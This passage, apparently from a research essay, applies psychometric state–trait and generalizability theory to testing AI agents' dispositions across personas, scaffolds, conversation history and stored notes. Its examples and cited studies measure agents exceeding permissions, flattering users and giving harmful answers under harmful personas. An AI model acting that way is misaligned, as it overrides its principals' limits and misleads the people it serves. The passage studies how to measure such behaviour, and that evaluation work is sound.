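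| Model, everything else as error | 0.20 / 0 / 0.20 | One score is a poor measure of a model's disposition across contexts. | Reliability is low, so the model has no stable disposition and mostly behaves at random. |
| Conversation, both behaviors in one rollout | 0.80 / not separable / at least 0.80 | An agent's willingness on one turn predicts its willingness on another turn of the same conversation. | The model will be equally willing in the next conversation. |
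| One model under one persona | 0 / 0.33 / 0.33 | This agent has an average willingness, and its scores vary with the history. | Consistency is zero, so the agent has no stable disposition. |

### What averaging adds

The consistency of 0.20 applies to a single score, but researchers can use more than one. *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* describes how psychologists once disputed whether stable traits exist. In response, Epstein proposed inferring traits from behavior averaged over many instances, as Allport had already suggested.

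If the tester runs each model in ten independent contexts and takes one score from each, both the state variance of 50 and the error variance of 30 shrink to a tenth. The consistency of the average is

20 / (20 + 5 + 3) = 0.71

The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict the reliability of a longer test, gives the same answer: (10 × 0.20) / (1 + 9 × 0.20) = 0.71. By the same formula, a consistency of 0.80 would take 16 contexts and 0.90 would take 36. *The stable component of maternal depressive symptoms* uses a generalized version to convert coefficients for half a questionnaire into coefficients for the whole.

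The contexts have to be independent. Ten scores from separate rollouts in one context give only 20/(20 + 50 + 3), or 0.27. Ten histories give 20/(20 + 35 + 1.5 + 3), or 0.34, if each model keeps its own persona throughout, because the persona and its interaction with the model never average out. A developer who tests an agent in thousands of conversations under one system prompt could therefore measure that agent almost perfectly and still know little about how the model behaves with other prompts.

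If all models get the same ten personas, with a separate history for each run, the personas' main effects cancel in comparisons between models. The consistency of the average rises to 20/(20 + 1 + 1.5 + 3), or 0.78, but only for ranking models. Those main effects still count as error in estimates of a model's actual level, so the coefficient there remains 20/28, or 0.71. Rocha and colleagues call the coefficient for ranking a generalizability coefficient and the one for actual levels a dependability coefficient.

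A tester with only one model can report a margin of error instead. Tavakol and Brennan use the square root of the error variance to put a confidence interval around a student's score. For an average over ten contexts, the error variance is 80/10 = 8, and its square root is about 2.8 points. If the errors are normally distributed, a model that averages 50 has a confidence interval of roughly 44 to 56 for its true average. The tester can estimate the error from the spread of that model's own ten scores, without data from other models. If I had to give a regulator a single result about one model, I would give this interval and a list of the contexts rather than any of the coefficients.

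### Which designs separate the components

As with the two items answered on two days, a tester can work out the components by subtracting covariances:

| What two scores share | Covariance | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 20 | model: 20 |
| Persona only | 25 | persona: 25 |
| History only | 15 | history: 15 |
| Model and persona | 55 | interaction: 55 − 20 − 25 = 10 |
| Model, persona and history | 70 | no further interactions: 70 − 55 − 15 = 0 |
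| Model, persona, history and rollout | 80 | seed: 80 − 70 = 10 |
| Model, persona, history and wording, in separate rollouts | 80 | wording: 80 − 70 = 10 |

Subtracting the seed's 10 and the wording's 10 from the 30 left over after the first 70 gives a residual of 10.

The table requires a crossed design, in which every model is tested with every persona and every history. In a nested design, each model has its own set of personas. The tester can still estimate the model's 20, but the persona and the interaction merge into a single 35. If each model has only one persona, as when each company supplies its own assistant, the model, persona and interaction merge into a single 55, and the tester can't distinguish a bold model from a cautious model with a bold persona. Human studies usually have to accept nesting because, as Geiser and colleagues describe, a person's occasions are nested within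 that person, but model testers can choose a crossed design.

The number of scores per combination also matters. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, combined 300 writers, 2 tasks, 6 encoders (models that turn a text into numbers) and 4 scoring heads (components that turn those numbers into a grade). This produced 14,400 scores but only one per combination, so the study couldn't separate the four-way interaction from error. Scoring only one behavior, once per combination of model, persona and history, would likewise merge the three-way interaction of those factors with seed, wording and residual.

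With two behaviors but only one rollout per combination, the tester would know that the covariance between the behaviors is 80, but not how much of it comes from the seed. Rerunning some contexts with a new seed would show this. The tester also needs to use the same wording twice in some contexts, in separate rollouts. The table assumes that only the wording makes those two scores more alike. If some models are always more likely to open folders than to change settings, testing the same behavior in both rollouts would add that difference to the wording component.

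Subtracting covariances is practical even in small studies. *Stability of individual differences in executive functions in kindergarten children* uses it because the sample was too small for a full latent-variable model, and cites evidence that the method is nearly unbiased with as few as ten people. But the estimate is still imprecise when there are few models, as in the creativity study. Even with 20 unrelated models and every other component known exactly, the 95 percent interval for the consistency of 0.20 would run from about 0.13 to 0.35.

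Variance estimates can also be negative, even though a variance can't be. Hung's estimates of the variance between models were negative for four of the 15 outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the loss of memory between conversations. Hung set these estimates to zero but cautions that a negative estimate means the design couldn't separate the variance component from noise, not that the component is absent.

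Hung also simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the question format had no effect. The analysis still attributed an average of 28 percent of the model-specific differences to the format, and at most 44 percent, compared with 88 percent in the real data. Anyone who estimates components from a handful of models should run a similar simulation, because without one, a share of 28 percent would look like a real effect.

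### When effects do not simply add up

The invented study has one interaction, but real agents probably have many. A history in which the user says "just get it done" may embolden a reckless persona and have no effect on a cautious one. If the tester leaves out this interaction, its effect is counted in the other components.

A small main effect can also hide large interactions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 percent of the variance in outcomes. One scaffold splits a task among several copies of a model and then combines their answers. On the same test of flattery, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These two changes average to an increase of one point.

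For yes-or-no behaviors, whether the analysis finds an interaction between persona and model can depend on the scale. Suppose a persona multiplies the odds of exceeding permissions by four in every model. A model that did so 2 percent of the time now does it 7.5 percent of the time, and one at 50 percent goes to 80. The analysis finds an interaction on the percentage scale, because the increases differ, but none on the log-odds scale, where every model shifts by the same amount. Vispoel, Lee and colleagues, in *Using Structural Equation Modeling to Reproduce and Extend ANOVA-Based Generalizability Theory Analyses*, found a related effect in psychological questionnaires. Reliability differed much more between raw scores and the continuous scale assumed to underlie them when the answers had only two options. A tester who scores behaviors as yes or no should therefore report which scale the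 components refer to.

The variances sum to 100 only if the components are also independent. In an experiment, the tester ensures this by crossing models with personas. In records of real use, companies may choose bold models for agents they also instruct to be bold. If the model and persona effects correlated at 0.5, their covariance would add about 22 to the total, which could not be attributed to either one alone.

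## System prompt, persona instruction and scaffold: part of the person or part of the situation

In the invented study of office agents, counting the persona as part of the person instead of the situation raised consistency from 0.20 to 0.55. People can disagree about how to classify system prompts, personas and scaffolds because these are set before a conversation begins and often stay the same for thousands of conversations. A company that looks only at its own logs never sees them vary, so their effects look like the character of its agent. The developer sees them vary all the time because many companies use its model.

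### Tasks and characters

A system prompt can give a model a task, such as "Answer questions about baggage allowances and pass refund requests to a colleague", and a character, such as "You are a blunt, impatient veteran of the check-in desk". The task is like a job assignment, which is part of a person's situation. We don't think an accountant becomes somebody else when she moves from audits to tax returns. The character should stay the same across tasks, as we expect a person's character to.

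The wording of an instruction doesn't always show whether it sets a character or a job. "You are a lawyer" sounds like a character, but a model may treat it as a job. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, gave three open models 50 roles of this kind, such as researcher and debugger, and asked the models about themselves. Qwen 3 32B, told to be an economist and asked where it came from, replied that it was a language model developed under Alibaba, so it had taken the job without giving up its identity. When the researchers pushed its internal activity away from its usual pattern, it said it was born in São Paulo.

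A tester therefore has to look at what an instruction does to behavior. Two tests help, one for interaction and one for measurement invariance.

### Does the persona only shift the scores?

The interaction test needs several personas and several settings, with every persona tested in every setting. A tester can then split the scores as Haase and colleagues did, with personas in place of models and settings in place of prompts. If the interaction between persona and setting is zero, a persona raises or lowers the scores by the same amount everywhere. These invented scores show how often an agent exceeds its permissions, in percent:

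| | Routine task | Tight deadline |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 20 | 40 |
| Brisk persona | 35 | 55 |
| Loyal persona | 20 | 70 |

Both personas raise the average by 15 points. The brisk persona does so evenly across settings, so a tester can reasonably model it as a situation effect and roughly estimate the model's score in a new setting by adding 15 to its score there without a persona. The loyal persona has no effect on routine tasks and adds 30 points under a deadline. It changes how the model responds to settings, as we would expect of a different person, so results obtained without this persona are a poor guide to how the model will behave with it.

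A developer can use the test to judge whether to expect results from one persona to carry over to another, but not to settle who the person is. After a sleepless night, a man may snap at his colleagues but act as usual when alone. That is an interaction, but he is still the same man. Two sisters may differ by the same amount in every setting, which is zero interaction, and still be two people. A finding of zero interaction also applies only to the settings in the study. The loyal persona would have looked harmless in a study that used only routine tasks.

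### GPT-5.2 in an electronics shop

Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, crossed a character instruction with a task-like one. They gave GPT-5.2 one of six personality conditions (no trait, or a high level of one of the Big Five traits). They also gave it one of three roles (a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there) and one of three styles (unspecified, emotional or rational). They generated 20 ten-turn dialogues for each of the 54 combinations in each language, for a total of 1,080 in English and 1,080 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how strongly GPT-5.2's lines expressed each trait, from 1 to 5.

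The table gives omega squared, an estimate of the share of variance that each factor explains, for English dialogues with no style instruction. Each row compares dialogues with no personality instruction to dialogues with an instruction to show a high level of that row's trait.

| Expressed trait | Personality | Role | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
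| Extraversion | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Agreeableness | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Neuroticism | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

If the personality instruction counts as part of the person and the role counts as the situation, openness has a consistency of about 0.25 and an occasion specificity of about 0.55. For neuroticism, the figures are 0.93 and 0.04. If the weights count as the person, the study has only one person, and all of this variance belongs to the state.

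Whether a persona passes the interaction test depends on the trait. The extraversion instruction raised extraversion by about the same amount in all three roles, so it was a pure shift. For conscientiousness, the interaction was larger than either main effect. In the salesperson role, the overall profiles for every personality condition except neuroticism were close together, so a task can largely override a character that the same prompt assigns.

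The share of variance each factor explains also depends on what else varied. When Nagao and colleagues held the chat role fixed and varied the style instead, the personality instruction explained 73 percent of the variance in openness rather than 25 percent. When all three factors varied, personality explained 31 percent, role 25 percent and their interaction 14 percent. None of these figures is therefore a general measure of a personality prompt's strength.

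The study's interaction of 0.07 between the neuroticism instruction and style is probably an artifact of the scale. Dialogues with the instruction got the highest possible score whatever the style, so an emotional style could raise the score only when the instruction was absent. On a scale with a higher maximum, an emotional style might have raised scores by the same amount with or without the instruction.

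A language model produced the ratings. They correlated with those of a second model, o3-mini, at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness, and no human raters checked either set.

### One personality in four settings

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, kept the personality instructions constant and changed the setting more drastically. Each agent was assigned a high or low level of one Big Five trait, and its partner had no personality instruction. The two made small talk, argued over a refund, agreed on which of five artworks to rescue first from a burning museum, or talked about the partner's troubles, such as a failed exam.

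In a language model's ratings of the conversations, the differences between high and low versions of a trait were clearest in the small talk and the museum task, and weaker in the refund dispute and the conversations about troubles. By this measure, the persona's effect depended on the setting.

A word-counting program gave a different result. Agreeable agents scored 10.3 on positive-emotion words in small talk and disagreeable ones 4.6, and both figures stayed within 0.1 of these values in the other three settings. By this measure, the persona changed scores by almost the same amount in every setting. The two measures can disagree because the rating model had information about the setting and the word counter did not. A rater may well score the same friendly sentence differently in a quarrel than in small talk, in which case some of the interaction between persona and setting comes from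 the rater. But word counts can miss real differences in agents' goals.

Behavior could help decide between them, but the evidence is limited. In the museum task, neurotic agents reached agreement in 90 percent of dialogues and calm ones in 30 percent. In the refund dispute, the order reversed, with neurotic agents at 0 percent and calm ones at 10 percent. All the agreement rates are multiples of ten, which would be consistent with ten dialogues per condition, so the reversal may rest on a single dialogue.

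Han and colleagues interpret the variation across settings as adaptation to the goals of each conversation, in line with Whole Trait Theory, which expects a person's states to vary. This treats the persona as the person, with large state residuals. The data also fit the view that the weights are the person and the persona is one part of a complicated situation, and the size of the interaction is the same on either view.

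### Do the scores still mean the same thing?

The interaction test takes for granted that a score of 40 means the same under every persona. Measurement invariance is the condition that makes this true. A standard model for item i is

score = ν + λ·ξ + ε

where ξ is the latent attribute, such as flattery. The intercept ν is the item's score when the attribute is zero, the loading λ is how strongly the item responds to the attribute, and ε is error. Sühr and colleagues describe the loading as the signal that an answer carries about the attribute. An item is invariant across personas if ν and λ are the same for all of them.

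Suppose a tester measures flattery with two behaviors, praising weak work and keeping quiet about a mistake, each scored from 0 to 100. Without a persona, both scores equal the model's level of flattery, ξ. If the model is told to act as a cheerful coach, who praises people as part of the job, the praise score becomes 30 + 0.5·ξ, while the score for keeping quiet still equals ξ.

| Level of the attribute | Average without a persona | Average as a coach |
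|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 45 |
| 80 | 80 | 75 |

The coach appears to flatter more at the lower level and less at the higher level, though the attribute is equal in each row. The example also produces a false interaction. If a setting raises flattery from 40 to 80 under both conditions, the score rises by 40 points without the persona and by 30 with it. A tester should therefore check invariance before interpreting an interaction.

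How serious a failure of invariance is depends on which constants differ. If only the intercepts differ, a tester can still compare how much the attribute varies under each persona, but not its average level. If the loadings differ, the tester can compare neither. If some items stay invariant, like keeping quiet about a mistake in this example, the tester can use them to put the personas on one scale. If none do, or if the items no longer group into the same factors, there is no common trait to estimate and an average over personas is meaningless.

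Invariance between two personas doesn't show that they are the same person either, because a good questionnaire works the same way for different people. Sühr and colleagues point out that when invariance fails between humans and models, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in the two groups. A failure between two personas is ambiguous in the same way. Testing for invariance also requires data in which the attribute varies under each persona, for example from many models or many conversations, because a loading can't be estimated if the attribute stays constant.

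Researchers have mostly applied the invariance test to humans and models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that the five-factor structure found in people can fit models' answers very badly even when Cronbach's alpha looks acceptable, so agreement among the items can't replace an invariance test.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) comes closer to comparing personas. Telling models to answer as members of demographic groups moved their questionnaire answers in the directions typical of those groups. The same instructions also moved the models' text-generation probabilities, but in no coherent direction. This isn't a formal test of invariance, but it shows how a tester with only the questionnaire would wrongly conclude that the persona had changed the model's values.

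*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that invariance is hard to achieve even between human cultures, and that using it to judge how well models simulate personalities is "trivial and irrelevant". This is a fair objection to treating a failed invariance test as proof that a model lacks a humanlike mind, but anyone who wants to average scores over ten personas still needs a common scale, whatever the reason for the failure.

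### Identity as a state

In the theory, a person keeps one identity while situations come and go. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that identity itself changes with the situation. The same woman is an employee in a meeting, a parent at the school gate and a friend at dinner, and each identity has its own norms. They write a person's behavior as

Y = f(τ, I, X) + ε

where τ stands for stable attributes, I for the identity that the context calls up, X for the situation and ε for noise. In latent state–trait terms, I is part of the state.

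Harry and Feng write about simulated people. Companies and researchers ask language models to act out written profiles and use the answers in place of survey responses. Nearly all such simulations give each person one fixed profile, and they claim to prove that a single fixed profile can't reproduce what is specific to a real person.

The proof concerns the interaction between person and context, which is what remains of a score after subtracting the effects of each. For a real person, they split this remainder into a part that is typical of people with similar identities and a part Δ that is that person's own. Two people who both distrust hospitals may still react differently to the same advertisement. In a simulation with fixed profiles, the remainder is a function of the profile and the context, plus random noise. They then make two assumptions:

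- The profile contains no information about Δ beyond the person's identity and demographics.
- The contexts in which the person appears contain no such information either.

It follows that the simulated remainder has zero covariance with Δ.

This is not very surprising given the assumptions, because no function can extract information that its inputs lack. It is still useful, because it implies that a larger model won't help and that a longer profile will help only if it includes the missing kind of information. Harry and Feng acknowledge that a profile built from records of how someone behaved in many settings could include it.

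They also bound the covariance for cases where the assumptions hold only roughly. It is at most 4M²·√((a + b)/2), where M is the largest possible size of a remainder and a and b are the amounts of information that leak through the profile and the context. But the covariance can never exceed M², so the bound stops being informative once the total leak reaches one eighth of a nat, the natural unit of information. At a total leak of 0.01 nats, the bound is already 0.28M².

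The proof allows a fixed persona to react to settings in complex ways, and so fail the pure-shift test badly, without reacting as any particular human would.

Harry and Feng tested their alternative with Claude Haiku 4.5 on posts by 1,667 Reddit users, with three posts per user, each in a different forum. Their design picks an identity for each person and forum, and the model acts it out. Differences between people accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in the real posts, averaged over five personality traits. That share was 91 percent with fixed profiles, or 80 percent when the prompt also mentioned the forum. The new design came much closer to the real posts, at 28.5 percent, but the share was still 24 to 65 times too high for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness.

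The 1 percent figure is somewhat uncertain. With only one post per person per forum, the data can't separate the effect of the forum from error in scoring a short text. Much of the other 99 percent may be error.

None of the designs captured what was specific to individuals. The correlation with Δ was 0.026 for fixed profiles and 0.004 for the new design, and the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.04 or more.

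A second test used a published survey of 829 Black adults in the United States about advertisements for a clinical trial. People with high or low trust in the healthcare system reacted less favorably to an advertisement about blood pressure than people with moderate trust. Six coefficients describe this pattern. The new design got the direction of two right, fewer than the three expected from guessing. Fixed profiles got five right, but adding one sentence about the advertisement's theme reduced that to none. The new design did reproduce the general effect of trust on the ratings, and switching the active identity to a medical skeptic lowered an advertisement's appeal by 1.76 points on the five-point scale. The model readily acts out an identity, but choosing the right one for the context is difficult.

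The argument gives a human precedent for counting a persona as a state, but it doesn't show that an airline should count its assistant's persona that way. Unlike a person's identities, the airline's instruction doesn't change with the situation, and the assistant doesn't have to match any real individual's reactions.

### Persona directions inside the model

With an open model, researchers can also measure how a persona changes activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. Lu and colleagues had each of three models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, with 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main directions in which the averages differed. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions captured 70 percent of the variance between roles. The most important direction ran from fantastical characters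 to the model's default assistant.

In Gemma 2, the main directions were nearly the same before and after assistant training. The weights thus seem to contain a space of possible characters, and the context determines the model's position in it. Beckmann and Butlin similarly hypothesize from this kind of work that personas share most of their underlying circuitry and differ along only a few directions. This looks more like one person in several states than several people sharing a body.

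The position also moves without any persona instruction. Lu and colleagues ran conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users and no system prompt. The models stayed near the assistant position when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the reply's position, but only about 10 percent of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply.

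Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message, not on the model's previous position. That favors a state reading, but less strongly than the figures make it appear. Each conversation kept to one kind of subject, such as code or grief, so the latest message also identifies the kind of conversation. Differences between conversations could therefore account for much of the 53 to 77 percent. If each message reset the position, and messages varied freely within a conversation, they should also predict much more of the change in position than they do.

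The position of a model's activations relative to the assistant affects its behavior. Instructions to play a harmful character got harmful answers from the three models in 65 to 89 percent of attempts. When the researchers kept the activations of two models from moving too far from the assistant, the rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60 percent with no loss on tests of ability. But distance from the assistant doesn't fully describe a persona. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

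If a persona only added a constant to the activations, we might expect it to behave like a simple shift. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) derives something close to this from a simplified model, in which personas act as "directional amplifiers" whose effects nearly add together. But an amplifier doesn't quite add a constant, because the amount it adds depends on what the context has produced. If it strengthens a component by half, it adds 1 where the context has produced 2, and 2 where the context has produced 4. The persona therefore interacts with the setting. *PersonaManifold* (2026) also departs from a linear model, mapping about 2,000 personas by how they differ from a neutral state and treating them as points on a curved surface.

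Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found that a persona changed how concepts relate to one another, which no constant shift can do. They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and recorded its activations for 9,493 common words. They then placed the words on scales such as good to bad and liberal to conservative, which they built from pairs of opposite words under each persona. Without a persona, positions on these two scales were unrelated (correlation 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer to "liberal" were also nearer to "good" (0.75), and under the conservative persona, words nearer to "conservative" were nearer to "good" (0.79).

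Personas also affect measurements of a model's internal states. Kozlowski and colleagues trained detectors of truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, without giving the model a persona. When they applied the detectors to controversial statements, the results were politically slanted and depended on the persona.

One explanation is that the detector correctly read that the model, as a conservative, represents a claim as true. The model's state would then have changed while the scale stayed the same. Another is that the direction that represents truth may have moved, in which case the readings under the two personas aren't comparable and measurement invariance has failed. Both may happen at once, since the positions of words and the scales both changed. The two political personas are also an extreme case, because they were chosen for their disagreement. Even so, most relations between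 words stayed much the same under both.

Situations also change a model's internal representation of a persona. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) identified neurons linked to personality in Qwen and Llama models and found that these neurons' activity varied with the topic of the question.

The interpretability work favors treating the persona as a state when the claim is about the weights, because one set of weights can take up many personas and an ordinary conversation can move the model from one toward another. But the work also counts against treating personas as random noise around one average, because a persona can reorganize the model's concepts as well as shift its scores. A description of a released model should therefore treat the important personas as fixed situations and report a separate trait for each. The airline can count its own persona as part of the person, as long as it doesn't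 extend the results to another persona without testing that persona.

### Three readings of a scaffold

A scaffold can be a method of observation, a situation, or part of the unit being measured, and the same scaffold may be all three.

A scaffold is part of the measurement method when it changes how a question reaches the model or how the answer comes back. For example, *Safety Under Scaffolding* compares direct questions with three scaffolds across six models and four safety tests, with 60,112 scored answers. Pooled over the tests, 75.9 percent of answers to direct questions were safe. Two of the scaffolds had rates within a percentage point of that. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered the rate to 68.6 percent.

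Most of the tests were multiple choice, but this scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question, so the copies were answering a different kind of question from the one in the test. In a sample of 150 split questions, 75 had recognizable option markers before the split, but at most five of the resulting questions at any position did.

The format of a question matters a good deal by itself. On the same items, 33.7 percent of multiple-choice answers resisted flattering the user, against 53.3 percent of open-ended answers, though the two formats were also scored differently. The splitting scaffold lowered scores on the tests of bias and truthfulness, but format alone doesn't explain this, because open-ended questions gave higher scores than multiple-choice ones on both tests. The loss probably arises when the scaffold turns free answers back into a choice, or from the splitting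 itself.

Capability scores also depend on format. In the same comparison, the models correctly answered 85.4 percent of questions from the MMLU knowledge test in multiple-choice form and 76.2 percent in open-ended form. These scores measure what the models can do, not what they tend to do, and removing the answer options need not make a model more or less honest. But the difference shows that a model's score can be incomplete without the question format, even when the models and questions are the same.

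A scaffold is part of the situation when it changes which actions the model can take. A model without file access can't delete a log, so a deletion rate of zero in that condition is not evidence about its disposition to delete logs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* provides little evidence about this kind of effect, because its tool-using scaffold offered only a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and models called a tool in about a quarter of the runs.

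*Safety Under Scaffolding* found small average effects, but it cites other work that points to larger ones. In one study of 750 tasks for agents that act in a physical environment, the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. Another study found that safety training that worked in chat failed to prevent misalignment in agentic settings. *Safety Under Scaffolding* did not test scheming, so its results are not evidence about how scaffolding affects scheming.

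Scaffolds also contain instructions. In one of the three, a second copy of the model is prompted to review each answer for unsafe, biased or flattering content. This scaffold raised resistance to flattery by 2.1 points, but the study can't separate the effect of the extra review from the effect of the prompt's wording. A tester could do so by varying the internal prompts while keeping the software fixed, then varying the software while keeping the prompts fixed.

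### When an agent keeps notes

A scaffold is most plausibly part of the measured unit when it stores memories between conversations. Suppose two copies of the same weights work for different managers. One has written in its notes that its manager dislikes being asked for permission, and the other that its manager wants to approve every change. After a month, the first exceeds its permissions in 40 percent of tasks and the second in 10 percent, and these rates are stable from day to day.

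If the weights are the person, Monday and Friday are two occasions for one person. But the notes persist between them, so the two situations are not independent. Scores from the two days will agree more closely than the weights alone can explain, and the usual analysis will count the extra agreement as trait variance between two agents with identical weights. If the person is the weights together with the notes, it is correct to treat the agents as two people with different traits. This fits the revised theory of Steyer and colleagues, in which the person on each occasion includes everything that has happened to them so far. The trait can then change whenever the agent writes a new note.

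A tester can check how much the notes matter by swapping them between the two copies. If the rates switch, so that the first copy now exceeds its permissions in 10 percent of tasks and the second in 40 percent, the disposition belongs to the notes. If the rates don't change, some other difference is responsible, such as different system prompts. Many notes will make no difference because they record only a preferred invoice format or a client's name, and a tester can then treat them as part of the situation.

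Harry and Feng treat simulated people with a growing memory as a separate kind of system from those with a fixed profile, but neither of their experiments includes the kind with a growing memory. Ordinary safety tests also usually start with an empty memory. This keeps the occasions independent, but the agent tested differs from one that has built up memory over a year of use by a customer.

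## Conversation history and where one occasion ends

An agent's notes last from one conversation to the next only if the scaffold stores them. Conversation history builds up in every conversation, because the software sends the model the earlier text each time the model replies. A reply at turn 20 can depend on anything in the previous 19 turns. When the user opens a new conversation, the model no longer receives that text.

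If a language model has no memory feature, two fresh conversations with it are independent in a way that two sessions with a person never are. When Bohn and colleagues asked young adults about their attachment to a parent four times, at three-month intervals, situational effects left over from earlier occasions still explained up to 8 percent of the error-free variance. Between fresh conversations with the same weights, such carryover effects explain none of it. Within a conversation, a model's answers depend more on its earlier ones than a person's do, because people forget much of what they said an hour ago.

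History is also the hardest source to classify because, unlike a system prompt, it contains the model's own responses as well as what the user did. It is therefore partly the model's situation and partly its past behavior.

### Three ways to count a history

Suppose that a novelist discusses a manuscript with a model. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's expected flattery is 20 at turn 5, 30 at turn 15 and 40 at turn 25. A tester can describe this drift in three ways:

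| Treatment of the history | Result | Where the drift goes |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the situation, with each turn as an occasion | trait of 30 throughout | state residuals of −10, 0 and +10 |
| The whole conversation as one occasion | one latent state of 30 | variation inside the occasion |
| Part of the unit's past | traits of 20, 30 and 40 | trait change |

The first row relies on the assumption that these three histories represent all the situations the model may meet. It suits studies in which the tester writes the histories, because the situations are then fixed. If the conversation develops freely, the situations of neighboring turns overlap almost completely, so the usual assumption of independent state residuals fails.

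In the second treatment, the turns are indicators, like questionnaire items answered in one sitting. This makes different occasions independent, but the drift ends up in the error or in differences between early and late indicators. Reporting only the average of 30 hides a doubling of flattery.

The third treatment follows Steyer and colleagues, whose revised theory replaces the person with the person-at-time-t. The model at turn 25 has a past that the model at turn 5 didn't have, so it may have a different trait.

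The second treatment is usually best for a claim about a released model, provided the tester also reports scores by turn. Each new user starts with an empty history, so the number of conversations matters more than the number of turns. The third treatment suits an agent that works in one conversation for days, because its user wants to know how that particular agent will behave tomorrow.

### How an effect carries over

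Carry-over means that the effect of one situation lasts into the next occasion. Psychologists represent it with autoregressive models, in which a variable depends on its own earlier value. Leaving out the weights that let items differ, the model that Bohn and colleagues use is:

- score at turn t: Y = T + O(t) + ε
- deviation at turn t: O(t) = β·O(t−1) + ζ(t)

T is the trait at the start, and O(t) is the deviation from T at turn t. This deviation is a fraction β of the previous turn's deviation plus a new situational influence ζ(t). If β is 0, nothing carries over, and the model reduces to the ordinary latent state–trait model.

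Suppose a model has a politeness trait of 50, and an insult at turn 1 lowers its expected politeness by 8 points. With β = 0.5 and no other influences, the deviation is −8, −4, −2 and −1 over the first four turns, so the expected scores are 42, 46, 48 and 49. If a compliment at turn 4 raises expected politeness by 3 points, the deviation at that turn becomes −1 + 3 = 2 and the expected score is 52. With β = 0.9 and no compliment, the insult would still lower the expected score by almost 6 points at turn 4.

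The same rule applies to variances:

Var(O(t)) = β²·Var(O(t−1)) + Var(ζ(t))

The item in the earlier example has a trait variance of 5, a state variance of 3 and an error variance of 2. If β is 0.5 and the state variance stays at 3, then 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 of the state variance comes from earlier turns and the other 2.25 is new.

### When inertia looks like a trait

The basic method treated the covariance between two occasions as the trait variance, assuming that the occasions share only the trait. With carry-over, they also share part of the state, so the covariance between scores k turns apart is the trait variance plus βᵏ times the state variance.

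The next table compares two invented studies, each with many personas and one long conversation per persona. In the first, the trait variance is 5, the state variance is 3, the error variance is 2, and β is 0.5. In the second, the personas have no lasting differences, so the trait variance is 0. The state variance is 8, the error variance is 2, and β is 0.9.

| Turns apart | Covariance with a real trait | Covariance with no trait |
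|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

A tester who scores two neighboring turns and ignores carry-over finds a consistency of 0.65 in the first study and 0.72 in the second. The true values are 0.5 and 0. The personas in the second study have no lasting differences, but they look more consistent because their temporary states fade slowly from turn to turn.

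The difference appears at longer gaps, where the first column levels off at 5 and the second keeps falling toward zero. Attachment researchers use the same contrast to compare two theories. If early experience forms a prototype that keeps shaping the relationship, correlations over time should level off above zero. If new experiences can eventually overwrite the old ones, correlations should keep falling. In the study by Bohn and colleagues, the correlation with the first occasion fell over nine months, to 0.59 for feeling accepted and 0.83 for closeness. In their model, the initial trait accounted for most of what lasted, but four occasions are too few to show where the correlations would settle.

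A quicker method for testing language models is to give every persona a second, fresh conversation and calculate the covariance between scores from the two. Nothing carries over between the conversations, so the covariance would be 5 in the first invented study and 0 in the second. Autoregressive models are then needed only for questions about what happens within a conversation, or about agents with stored memories.

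Scoring more turns doesn't replace starting more conversations. With β = 0.9, averaging 20 consecutive turns reduces the state variance slightly less than averaging one turn from each of two fresh conversations. With β = 0.5, averaging 20 consecutive turns reduces it about as much as averaging one turn from each of seven fresh conversations.

A steady drift causes a different error. Geiser, Keller and colleagues (2015), in *Distinguishing state variability from trait change in longitudinal data*, note that classical latent state–trait models describe reversible variation around a fixed trait. If the trait itself changes, these models can give biased estimates of consistency and occasion specificity. They can also conceal the change if their parameters differ between occasions. In the novelist's conversation, a tester would need to check whether flattery ever returns to 20 before calling the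 rise a state.

### Did the state last or the trait change?

Psychologists disagree about how to define autoregressive effects under the revised theory. In the best-known model with carry-over, the trait-state-occasion model of 2005, there is one fixed trait, and deviations from it carry over to later occasions. Steyer and colleagues stated in 2015 that it is not a model of the revised theory, implying that researchers might do better to avoid it.

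The definitions in the revised theory suggest why. The trait at time t is the person's expected score at that time, regardless of what happens next. A person insulted at turn 1 is still somewhat less polite at turn 4, before anything new has happened. That remaining effect belongs to the person at turn 4, so it is part of the trait, and the state residual can contain only the effect of something new.

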